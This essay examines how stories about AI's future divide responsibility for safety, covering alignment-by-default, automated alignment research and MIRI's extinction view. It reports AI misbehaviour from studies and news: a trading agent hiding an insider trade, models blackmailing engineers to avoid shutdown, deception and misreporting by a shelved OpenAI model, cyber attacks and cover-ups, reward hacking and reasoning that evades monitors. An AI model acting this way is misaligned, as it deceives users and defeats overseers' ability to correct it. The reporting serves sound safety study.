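# How stories about the future of AI assign responsibility for safety

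## How a story about the future assigns responsibility

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident, or the pursuit of goals nobody wanted them to have. A large part of that effort is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of the debate concerns the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also concerns the possibility that one of them will build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

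People disagree sharply about how the development of AI will turn out. Some expect ordinary training and commercial pressure to produce aligned systems without a special effort (alignment by default), or expect AI to do the difficult research itself. Some think catastrophe is almost certain. Others trust a careful company, or expect governments to step in when the danger becomes plain, and still others think the outcome is open and many institutions will have to act. People usually argue over these views as predictions, but each also contains a division of labour. A future narrative is an account of how AI will develop that states or implies who acts, who waits and how it ends.

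### One story told in two ways

Take an invented example. In 2031 an AI company discovers that its newest model has been hiding mistakes from the people who supervise it.

In the company version, the engineers postpone the launch, use an older model to search the new one for the fault, and find it after eight months. The company releases the repaired model, and hospitals begin to use it.

In the inspection version, the engineers report the problem to a government inspector because a 2029 law requires them to. Legislators passed that law after a nurses' union spent two years collecting evidence of smaller failures. The inspector blocks the launch, a university team finds the fault after eight months, the company releases the repaired model, and hospitals begin to use it.

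The company version and the inspection version have the same danger, delay and happy ending, and neither uses the word "should". But a nurse, legislator or university researcher who hears the company version has no part in it. Nobody tells them to wait, but the plot gives them nothing else to do. In the inspection version all three have work, and the nurses had to start theirs in 2027.

Some evidence suggests that how a story is told affects whom its audience holds responsible. The political scientist Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, argued that television news covers problems such as poverty and terrorism mainly through particular episodes, and that this leads viewers to hold private individuals responsible rather than government. That work concerns news about present problems, and it measures opinions about responsibility, not behavior. Forecasts about AI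 may affect people in the same way, but showing this would take separate research.

Published accounts of AI assign responsibility to different people. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, makes governments responsible and says they must agree on a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. The investor Marc Andreessen gives responsibility to entrepreneurs and technologists and treats regulators as obstacles. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities, gives responsibility to affected communities working alongside researchers, and this includes refusing to build harmful systems.

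Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three narratives treat the future as settled unless people adopt the favoured remedy, and they call MIRI's fatalistic. That stretches the word, because fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome. MIRI forecasts extinction unless governments act, which gives governments a great deal of responsibility. The sample is also small, with one text per camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev leave open how such ideas reach policymakers.

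### Cause, blame and task

The word "responsible" has several meanings that are often confused in arguments about AI. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with a story about a sea captain, which Deborah Johnson retells in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, meaning it was his task. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning he caused it. A court then found him criminally responsible, meaning he was to blame. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible, but storms can only cause a wreck, not be blamed for it.

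Any of these can occur without the others. In Johnson's example, a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack causes an accident but is not to blame for it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Responsibility*, a customer slips and breaks a vase in a shop. The customer is arguably not to blame, but most people think that the customer owes the owner something. An environmental agency has the task of monitoring air pollution that it did not cause. Having a task can still affect who is blamed later. People blame the captain when the ship sinks because he had the job of keeping it safe.

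"The labs built it, so the labs must fix it" infers that whoever caused a problem has a duty to fix it. That may be a good inference, but it also requires that the labs are able to fix it. "I didn't build it, so it isn't my job" infers that someone who didn't cause the problem has no such duty. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political theorist Young (2006) gives a reason to resist this second inference. Writing about the global clothing trade, she proposed that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares a responsibility to help remedy it. This responsibility concerns the future more than the past and does not single out culprits, and people can meet it only by acting together. Applied to AI, the idea would give investors, customers and voters a share of the responsibility. Its weakness is practical, because a duty that millions of people share gives none of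 them a definite task. That invites diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less obliged to act when others could.

Experts on AI risk place responsibility for safety mainly on AI developers and governing bodies. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings over several rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. The experts rated seven kinds of actor on 24 risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 across nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 to 3 for responsibility across most risks, and 4 to 5 for vulnerability.

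Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as obligation (who should lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). Capability adds the means to act, which cause, blame and task leave out. But the experts gave one number for all three, so a 5 for governments could mean that governments are able to fix the problem, or that they ought to and can't.

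### Believing that action is possible, and acting

Even when a story gives a listener a task, the listener may do nothing. Psychologists explain part of this by efficacy beliefs, using distinctions that go back to Albert Bandura. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out an action. Response efficacy is the belief that the action would reduce the danger. A person can hold one belief without the other. A voter may be sure that she can write to her legislator but also sure that it will make no difference. A student may think that alignment research would help enormously but doubt that he is good enough to do any. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can bring about a result by acting together. For example, an employee who could never stop a product launch alone may think that three hundred employees could.

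These beliefs help explain why worry often does not lead to action. According to *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, people who are anxious about the climate may still fail to act because they think their actions do not matter. In Bandura's theory, as summarised in *From who we are to what we are willing to do*, people's sense of their own effectiveness influences not only whether they take part but also how much effort they make and how long they keep going.

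"Engagement" is too broad a term unless it is divided into four levels: attention, stated intention, action, and persistence over time. Someone can read about AI every day without intending to do anything about it, tell a pollster that she would sign a petition but never sign it, or sign it and soon forget the subject. Research often measures only the lower levels. For example, a 2016 study by Hart and Feldman, cited in *What motivates people to defend science*, linked self-efficacy and response efficacy to people's intentions to engage in climate advocacy, such as contacting officials and joining rallies, but did not measure whether they did so.

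### Twelve arguments for delay

Climate researchers have gone furthest in cataloguing how people accept a problem and still excuse inaction. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) describes twelve "delay discourses", arguments that accept that climate change exists but justify doing little about it or leaving it to others. Each one amounts to answering "no" to one of four questions.

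| Question | Argument | What its proponents claim |
|---|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility to act? | Individualism | Consumers should change their habits |
| | Whataboutism | Other countries or industries emit more and should go first |
| | The "free rider" excuse | Others will take advantage of whoever leads |
| Are transformative changes necessary? | Technological optimism | New technology will soon cut emissions |
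| | Fossil fuel solutionism | The fossil fuel industry is part of the solution |
| | All talk, little action | Recent progress and ambitious targets show that we already lead |
| | No sticks, just carrots | Only voluntary measures are acceptable |
| Is action desirable, given its costs? | Appeal to social justice | Climate policy will burden ordinary people and cost jobs |
| | Appeal to well-being | Giving up fossil fuels threatens basic living standards |
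| | Policy perfectionism | Ambitious policy would lose public support, so caution comes first |
| Is it still possible? | Change is impossible | Politics or human nature rules out strong measures |
| | Doomism | Catastrophe is already certain, and anything we do comes too late |

The co-authors started the list with their own suggestions, then refined it against written testimony to the Massachusetts legislature from 2013 to 2018 and media coverage in Germany, the UK, Norway and the US. Most of the examples come from politicians and industry. A British health secretary said, "I am told that electric planes are on the horizon". Nigel Farage saw no reason to close aluminium smelters in a country that produces 1.8 per cent of global carbon dioxide.

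Lamb and colleagues accept that such arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. In their view, an argument counts as delay when it misrepresents the problem, sets people against one another or makes action look impossible. They acknowledge that they did not measure how common the arguments are or what effect they have, so the typology's claims about discouragement are hypotheses.

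Several of the twelve have clear counterparts in debates about AI. "If we slow down, our rivals will race ahead" is the free rider excuse, and "Better models will solve alignment for us" is close to technological optimism. But a conditional commitment, which is a promise to take a safety measure only if competitors or other countries do the same, can be either an excuse for never taking it or an honest attempt to solve the free rider problem. A larger difficulty is that informed people disagree about whether large changes are necessary in AI and whether success is still possible. Lamb and colleagues could take it as established that emissions must fall a long way and that this remains feasible. Calling a "no" to either question about AI "delay" assumes the answer. The typology is more useful for locating the "no" in an account, after which one can ask what evidence supports it.

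### Context and intent

The typology also drew criticism within climate research. *Intent in climate delay discourses* (Lamb and Mattila, 2025) reports a 2023 objection by Pflieger and De Pryck that one cannot classify an argument without looking at who makes it, in what context and with what intent. They used social justice as an example. A group aligned with the fossil fuel industry may dwell on the unfairness of a climate policy to avoid the cost of regulation, while the people who will pay for the policy may raise the same point, sometimes in identical words, because they want a fairer one.

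Lamb and Mattila largely accept this, and they try to help lay readers judge intent by separating it from motive. Nobody can observe a motive, but people can infer intent, with more or less confidence, from what a speaker does. They reviewed studies of climate policy debate up to March 2024 and found that few discuss intent explicitly. Those that assess it usually look at a speaker's interests (whether they stand to lose from climate policy), behaviour (whether their votes or investments contradict their speeches) and track record (whether they have denied the problem before). Lamb and Mattila add three tests: how many arguments against policy the speaker makes at once, whether the speaker leaves the need for action unclear, and whether the statement comes from a professional communicator. The audience should doubt the speaker's good faith when several of these signs appear together, since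 any one of them proves little. Lamb and Mattila call this method subjective and imprecise, and they warn against using the label of delay to stifle citizens' concerns.

The test of interests probably works less well for AI. Labs gain from reassurance and may also gain from talk of how powerful their products are, while organisations that warn of catastrophe raise money by doing so. Behaviour is a better guide to intent, because anyone can compare a promise with what the speaker has spent, published or voted for. But even a sincere researcher can persuade students that there is nothing left for them to do, so judging a speaker's intent does not settle how an account affects its audience.

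### Four questions for any account of AI

These distinctions reduce to a few questions that one can put to any future narrative, whatever its forecast:

1. Who must act?
2. Who may wait?
3. Does the party with the task accept it?
4. Does that party have the means to do it, including the skill, the money, the legal authority and the time?

Only the third and fourth require looking at the world outside the narrative, and most of the problems are there. The experts rated developers and governments as mainly responsible. But Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while everyone shares the benefit. They conclude that without outside constraint, the actors with the most responsibility have structural reasons not to act. Aviation and medicine have the same mismatch between those who bear the risk and those who control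 it, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability compensate for it. Saeri and colleagues judge that such mechanisms for AI are only beginning or do not exist. In the company version of the invented story, the engineers accept the task and have eight months to spare. A listener should ask what would have happened if a rival had been due to launch in six weeks.

A story can reasonably name a responsible party, since societies rely on specialists, just as passengers do not inspect the engines themselves. One of the experts in the Delphi study argued that giving responsibility to the affected public "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability", since the public has little leverage. A story in which most people may wait for others to act could therefore be right. It goes wrong when the responsible party has not taken on the task, or cannot do it, and everyone else has stopped checking.

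An account can also encourage or discourage action regardless of whether it is true. If one citizen's letter really will not move a lab's release date, telling her so is accurate, but it gives her a reason to stop writing even where ten thousand letters would have worked. A mistaken forecast that superintelligence will arrive next spring might fill a safety training programme with applicants by winter, although the number of applications would not show how many of them would still be working on the problem a year later.

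## The view that alignment will come by default, or that AI will do the work

In some accounts of the future, people outside the AI companies need to do little to make AI safe. One view is that alignment will come by default. Another is that people need to align only one system, well enough that it can do the remaining safety research itself. Many researchers partly hold both views, but who does the work differs between them. It falls to the engineers who train and sell the products if alignment comes by default, and to AI systems that mostly do not exist yet, along with whoever checks their output, if safety research is automated.

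### The case that alignment is already happening

In the 2010s, people who worried about AI mostly expected that developers would reward a system for a measurable stand-in for what they wanted, such as a score, and that the system would end up pursuing the stand-in, or some stranger goal, at people's expense. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) considered whether a powerful enough system might instead learn human values during ordinary training. Wentworth thought this plausible but unlikely, and put the chance at about 10 per cent.

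Large language models have made alignment by default look much more plausible. They learn to predict text from an enormous quantity of human writing, and in doing so they learn what people consider honest, cruel or criminal. When developers then train a model by rewarding good answers, they need only bring out what it has already learned. They also have a commercial reason to do this well, because few customers will pay for an assistant that lies to them or deletes their files.

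In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued from the behaviour of AI models that alignment is basically happening. He notes that companies have used more and more reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results. On the old view, this should make models care more and more about the rewards, but he sees smarter models following intent better. He likens them to "the world's smartest 12-year-old".

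One of Garriga-Alonso's main examples is an experiment that appears to count against his view. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, set up a ChatGPT-based trading agent that made an illegal insider trade and then concealed it. Garriga-Alonso points to the messages the agent received beforehand. One trader flagged the risk of insider trading but passed on the tip anyway, and another said that a downturn might be coming and that everyone was counting on the agent. He thinks the agent took these messages as the kind of hint a manager gives when he wants someone to break the law but won't say so. The rate of misconduct fell to almost 0 per cent when the researchers' instructions strongly discouraged it, and rose to almost 100 per cent when they strongly encouraged it.

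He also cites Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, who trained a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity. The rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 per cent, and the detector kept working although they never updated it. He has seen less reward hacking (cheating on a task to collect the reward) than he would have expected, and thinks it declines with each new release. He finds less support in research on whether larger models better resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and calls the result "basically a wash".

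The objection he takes most seriously is that present models are too weak to misbehave on a large scale. His answer is that researchers can read the reasoning that models write out before they act, and "we have never observed them scheming to take over the world". A model too weak to carry out such a plan, he thinks, would also be too weak to hide it. For stronger models he gave an argument by induction in the discussion that followed the essay:

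1. Each new model is only a little smarter than the one before it.
2. An aligned model can therefore help supervise its successor's training and bring out the good values that the successor has learned from human text.
3. Today's models are aligned.
4. So the next one will be too, and the one after that.

He called this argument wrong as it stands, because the process could be unstable. But he thinks goodness is such a large target in human writing that developers will probably hit it.

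### What the replies disputed

The discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, and several replies denied that today's models are aligned. One commenter had given ChatGPT a scanned document and asked for quotations from it. ChatGPT invented some, and when the commenter insisted on real ones, it invented more. Garriga-Alonso repeated the test and got genuine quotations, but ChatGPT had found them elsewhere and did not mention that it could not read the file. He attributed this to unreliability. The commenter answered that unreliability might explain random mistakes, but these looked exactly like what the user had asked for, as one would expect from a system that people have rewarded for answers that look good.

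Others thought they could infer little from the absence of scheming. One wrote that hardly anyone plots at work to take over the world, because it would be a waste of time, but plenty of people scheme to get a promotion. Likewise, a model might begin to consider seizing power only once it had some chance of succeeding. Garriga-Alonso replied that models were trained on plenty of text about the theory that a capable AI would seek power, so they ought at least to mention it in their reasoning. Observing today's models cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about models with options that today's models lack.

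Models' written reasoning has also become worse evidence since Garriga-Alonso wrote in 2025. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for these reasons, Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic now puts more of its effort into inspecting models' internal activity directly. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have directed cyber attacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. An optimist can still call such models overeager rather than hostile, but Garriga-Alonso's description, "nice and somewhat naive", no longer covers their behaviour.

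Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agrees with much of what optimists say about current models but remains very worried about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach after long reflection and those that an average person would reach, he would probably choose Claude's.

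One reply to the view that alignment will come by default was that a lab with a working alignment method would still have to persuade every other lab to adopt it. That includes labs under hostile governments and labs whose leaders think the danger is imaginary. Each lab would then have to use the method at every stage of training and keep it working as models learn and update themselves. People who expect alignment by default don't assign this work to anyone, because they assume every serious developer will do it out of self-interest.

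### How much work "default" contains

The phrase "by default" covers two different claims. The strong claim is that alignment is a by-product of ordinary engineering, so nobody needs to do anything special. The weak claim is that present methods are good enough if somebody applies them. In the same way, people in a town that has had no cholera for a century can correctly say the disease is no longer a threat, as long as somebody runs the water treatment plant.

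Most of the optimists in the discussion hold the weak version. Despite his title, Garriga-Alonso writes that "we should still do all the obvious things for alignment" and watch for signs of trouble. Two commenters gave estimates that depend on somebody staffing and funding safety work. One gave alignment by default a chance of about 40 per cent, but defined the default as hundreds of very smart people working day and night on existing techniques. The other, who had come to think that the field was ahead of the problem, still put the chance of disaster from an AI takeover above 5 per cent, even assuming that a tenth of AI investment would go to safety.

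Garriga-Alonso also thinks there is plenty of other work for people whom alignment no longer needs. He wants them to stop factory farming from spreading, look after the welfare of AI systems, guard against bioterrorism and make sure that nobody gains permanent power over everyone else. He would also like models to have a more detailed version of human values, which is still alignment work. When a commenter pressed him, he agreed that it would be difficult to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from thieves, though he thought companies could do it with vetting, strict limits on access and "guys with guns". Readers who see only the title may not realize that he wants people to move to other problems rather than stop working.

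### How far alignment training carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so the weak version depends on whether training in some situations improves behaviour in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Earlier research at Anthropic had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, where they sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know why Claude 4 did this and how to stop it.

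Their explanation is awkward for the idea that human text teaches human norms. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, with hardly any examples of the model using software tools. They think that in situations the training did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing, which includes much science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

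They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They counted the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI not giving in to similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
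| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice conversations worked best for their size, even though the user faces the temptation in them and the model only discusses it. They also gave the best overall result on a broad automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test lowered the test score but did little for the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because the fault remains and developers lose their means of detecting it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude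 Opus 4.5, the first model to have the newer training. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, mixed with fictional stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

A small amount of well-chosen text moved the model a long way, which is encouraging for anyone who thinks goodness is a large target. But ordinary training had left the rate at 22 per cent, and the remedy depended on details. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer in the advice conversations to fit Anthropic's principles, and when they left out that step, the rate went back up to 19 per cent. Human choices also matter earlier in the process, because somebody has to write the statement of principles that a model studies before alignment training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*,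 Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values depending on which statement they studied.

Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Their tests cover only some possible failures, and they cannot rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action in untested circumstances. They call aligning superintelligent models an unsolved problem.

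By December Lindsey, at the same company, was writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was explaining a team's priorities, not reporting an experiment. This view is closer to the findings of Kutasov and colleagues than it sounds, because they had also found that the obvious training carried over badly, and their successes came mainly on Anthropic's smaller models in particular tests. Both are consistent with the view that alignment training can carry over to new situations but often does not, and that developers can find out which only by checking.

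### A model that OpenAI did not release

The belief that unsafe products do not sell can be compared with a real case from September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned debut in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves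 Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

OpenAI gave up a launch because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report in CNA. Customers would hate the faults, so commercial pressure and safety favored the same decision, but no customer had seen them. Customers can punish only the faults they notice, and a model that misreports its own work is hard to catch. They have even less reason to punish harm to strangers, such as the victims of a cyber attack.

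Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. It counts against the strong version, because ordinary training produced a model that was more capable but less aligned than its predecessor, whereas Garriga-Alonso had thought that each release was improving. The case is still consistent with the weak version, since staff found the problem with existing tests and OpenAI later released another model, announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). But that outcome depended on OpenAI paying people to look for problems and on managers listening to them. One case is not enough to tell how often that happens across the industry, and outsiders hear of a cancelled model only if someone at the company talks.

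### Leaving the research to AI

In July 2023 OpenAI made automated safety research its official plan. *Introducing Superalignment*, by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, set a goal of solving the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years and promised the effort a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike and Sutskever reasoned that people will not be able to supervise a system much smarter than themselves, so OpenAI would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a vast scale to work on aligning stronger systems. To align the first one, the team would train it with AI helping the human judges, search it for hidden faults, and deliberately build misaligned models to test whether the search could find them.

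The plan is attractive because people today would only need to align a system about as capable as a good researcher, rather than a superintelligence. People could still read and test its proposals, and checking a proposal is usually easier than inventing one. Many copies of the system could then work at once, so safety research could speed up along with the rest of AI research. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) gives automated alignment research a prominent place in its account of how to solve the problem.

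The human part of OpenAI's plan failed first. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the Superalignment team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic and later co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*.

Work on the idea continued after the team ended. Anthropic says that as AI begins to build itself, automating alignment research becomes more important if safety is to keep pace. The company has had Claude look for ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones. More recently, it had Claude, working on its own, train models to do better on public benchmarks for common alignment failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic has also automated part of its defence against misuse. In October 2026, it announced in its *Frontier Safety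 Roadmap Updates* that it had met its goal of building a system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It judged this by comparing the system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September.

Finding jailbreaks is well suited to automation because anyone can see whether a jailbreak works. Alignment research has no such simple check, and Anthropic calls measuring its success "enormously challenging". The work of Kutasov and colleagues shows some of the ways AI helpers can go wrong. Claude did much of the labour, inventing dilemmas, drafting answers and revising them. But when the researchers selected training examples with the AI judge that scored answers in Claude's normal training, the results were poor. They think the judge, like Claude, had a bad sense of how to behave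 in such situations. They also used Claude Sonnet 4 rather than Claude Opus 4 to write the advice conversations, because Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they were trying to remove. An automated researcher that aims at benchmark scores could also raise the scores without fixing the fault. Garriga-Alonso's induction has the same weakness, because a supervisor is least likely to notice the faults it shares with its successor.

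The plan also requires developers to move slowly enough to align each system, with the help of the last one, before they build the next. The same automated researchers can equally well work on making AI more powerful. A company's managers decide how much of the researchers' effort goes to safety, just as OpenAI's managers decided to promise Leike's team a fifth of the company's computing power.

People still have much to do before they can hand the work over to AI. Safety researchers have to align the first systems and judge what they produce, evaluators have to devise tests that the systems have not trained on, and someone must decide when to trust them. Developers need an AI to behave well in situations where it could successfully go rogue, which Carlsmith calls "dangerous inputs", but they can safely practise only in other situations. Legislators and the public have no part in this plan.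 The AI systems that would have the largest task do not exist yet and cannot accept it, so today's developers are accepting it on their behalf.

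## The view that catastrophe is almost certain

The plan to hand safety research over to AI depends on developers first aligning at least one capable system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, and Nate Soares, its president, think developers will fail and that nobody will get a second attempt. Their bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the best-known statement of the pessimistic view.

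The title makes the conditional claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Many people hear it as a prediction that somebody will build it and everyone will die. The probability of that prediction is the probability of the conditional claim multiplied by the chance that somebody builds superintelligence. Suppose a woman is 95 per cent sure of the conditional claim but thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that anyone will build it. Her estimate that AI will kill everyone this way is 19 per cent. If she thought the chance of building it was 90 per cent, her estimate would be about 86 per cent, although her view of the technology had not changed. People in the field call the final figure p(doom), and a listener can't tell from it whether the speaker is pessimistic about the engineering or the politics.

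Yudkowsky seems to have despaired of both. A 2025 *New York Times* profile, which Currier (2025) reposted, begins with him telling the reporter there was a 99.5 per cent chance that AI was going to kill him.

### The argument that nobody would survive

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, reduces the book's central argument to roughly these steps:

1. AIs built with anything like present methods will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
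2. The world that such AIs would most like to bring about would be worthless to people.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and bring it about.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with these methods, it will do that.

Yudkowsky and Soares base the claim about strange drives partly on a comparison with natural selection. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories, because they had inherited a taste for sweetness rather than a wish to be well fed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong in the same way, but to a greater degree. They also think that developers cannot learn from the most important mistake, because the first real test of their methods is the first AI able to take over.

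Some critics reject the claim about strange drives. Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on models having learned human values from human writing, and Carlsmith makes a related point against the comparison with evolution. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a goal, whereas an AI trained on human text has concepts of honesty and harm that training can use. He adds that anyone who was alarmed by "Sydney", the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, should be somewhat reassured by the reasonable behavior of later assistants. He still finds the claim about strange drives plausible. In one OpenAI experiment, a model deciding whether to cheat filled its reasoning with garbled, repeated phrases about illusions and possible watchers.

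Carlsmith mainly objects to the book's step from strange drives to disaster. He sees its argument as a new version of an older one, in which an AI with anything short of perfect values ruins the world by pursuing those values too hard. That is a sensible fear about an all-powerful ruler, and he would not trust a human in that position either. But developers are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions safely, and an assistant doesn't need perfect values. Calling an AI alien means that it will behave oddly in some situations that its training didn't cover. Everyone dies only if the AI behaves oddly in situations where it could do enormous harm, and does so by seizing power. An image classifier can mistake a doctored photograph of a gorilla for a school bus, which is an alien mistake but doesn't make image classifiers useless or dangerous in general.

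Defenders of the book can answer that a superintelligence will not remain an assistant. An AI that pursues any long-term goal has a reason to stop people from shutting it down, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Carlsmith agrees that developers have to overcome this, which he calls the core difficulty, but he denies that anyone has shown that a small flaw in training would be enough to make them fail. So the two sides disagree about how reliably an AI will accept correction once it is able to refuse, and experiments on weaker systems provide only limited evidence about that. If Carlsmith is right, the book's conditional claim weakens from "everyone dies" to "everyone might die", and alignment researchers have a lot of work to do.

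### Work for governments and voters

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must stop the race. *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the book's website, calls a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward". The site also carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which puts nearly all the duties on states:

- States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a measure of the arithmetic that training takes. Frontier labs already use far more.
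- They would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could order a pause.
- Within 120 days they would move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites open to inspection.
- They would deny such chips to countries that stayed outside the treaty.

The drafters say that they are not policymakers and that many of the numbers are guesses. They take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one precedent, but acknowledge in their notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it and that North Korea did so after leaving. Their treaty would have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because, by their reasoning, the world would not survive even one country building one superintelligence, though it has survived these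 failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

Another page on the site, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, predicts that leaders will sincerely keep to a treaty if they believe that they and their children will die, but it leaves open whether they will come to believe this.

Ordinary citizens have a smaller part, which is to make leaders believe it. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, also on the site, asks people to pledge to march in Washington. The organisers will schedule the march only when 100,000 people have pledged, because a small march can send the wrong message. Each pledge is a conditional commitment by one person, which spares people from turning up to a poorly attended march but delays any march until the threshold is reached. At one count the page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1 per cent of the number required.

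### Less work for alignment researchers

This account gives alignment researchers the least to do, though most other accounts rely on them. In its mission update, MIRI (2024) wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction, and that policy and communications would probably take priority over its own research. Yudkowsky and Soares went further than some of their colleagues and thought people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They thought people should first find ways to enhance human minds, then leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted.

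In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky said that anything less than an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The Decoder took this to mean that he considers interpretability research and model evaluations meaningless. MIRI's published positions are milder. The mission update kept some alignment research going, and the draft treaty lets the new agency permit safety evaluations. The treaty also lets states contribute to alignment research voluntarily, though it makes chip inspections compulsory.

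This view also creates work for researchers outside alignment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, asks American national security officials and AI governance specialists to settle the main open research questions, develop the means to shut down dangerous AI work and lay the groundwork for agreements between countries. Someone must work out, for example, how an inspector can tell what a chip is doing. An alignment researcher who accepts the conditional claim might reasonably retrain for this kind of work.

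Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. In a note to the mission update, staff member Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term, and that it should aim technical arguments at regulators and lab decision-makers. A commenter objected to the pessimism itself. The commenter estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. The commenter noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it, and worried that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would stop people from trying. If the commenter is right, the forecast helps to make itself true by discouraging newcomers, which leaves fewer people to work on the problem.

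### Working when the odds are bad

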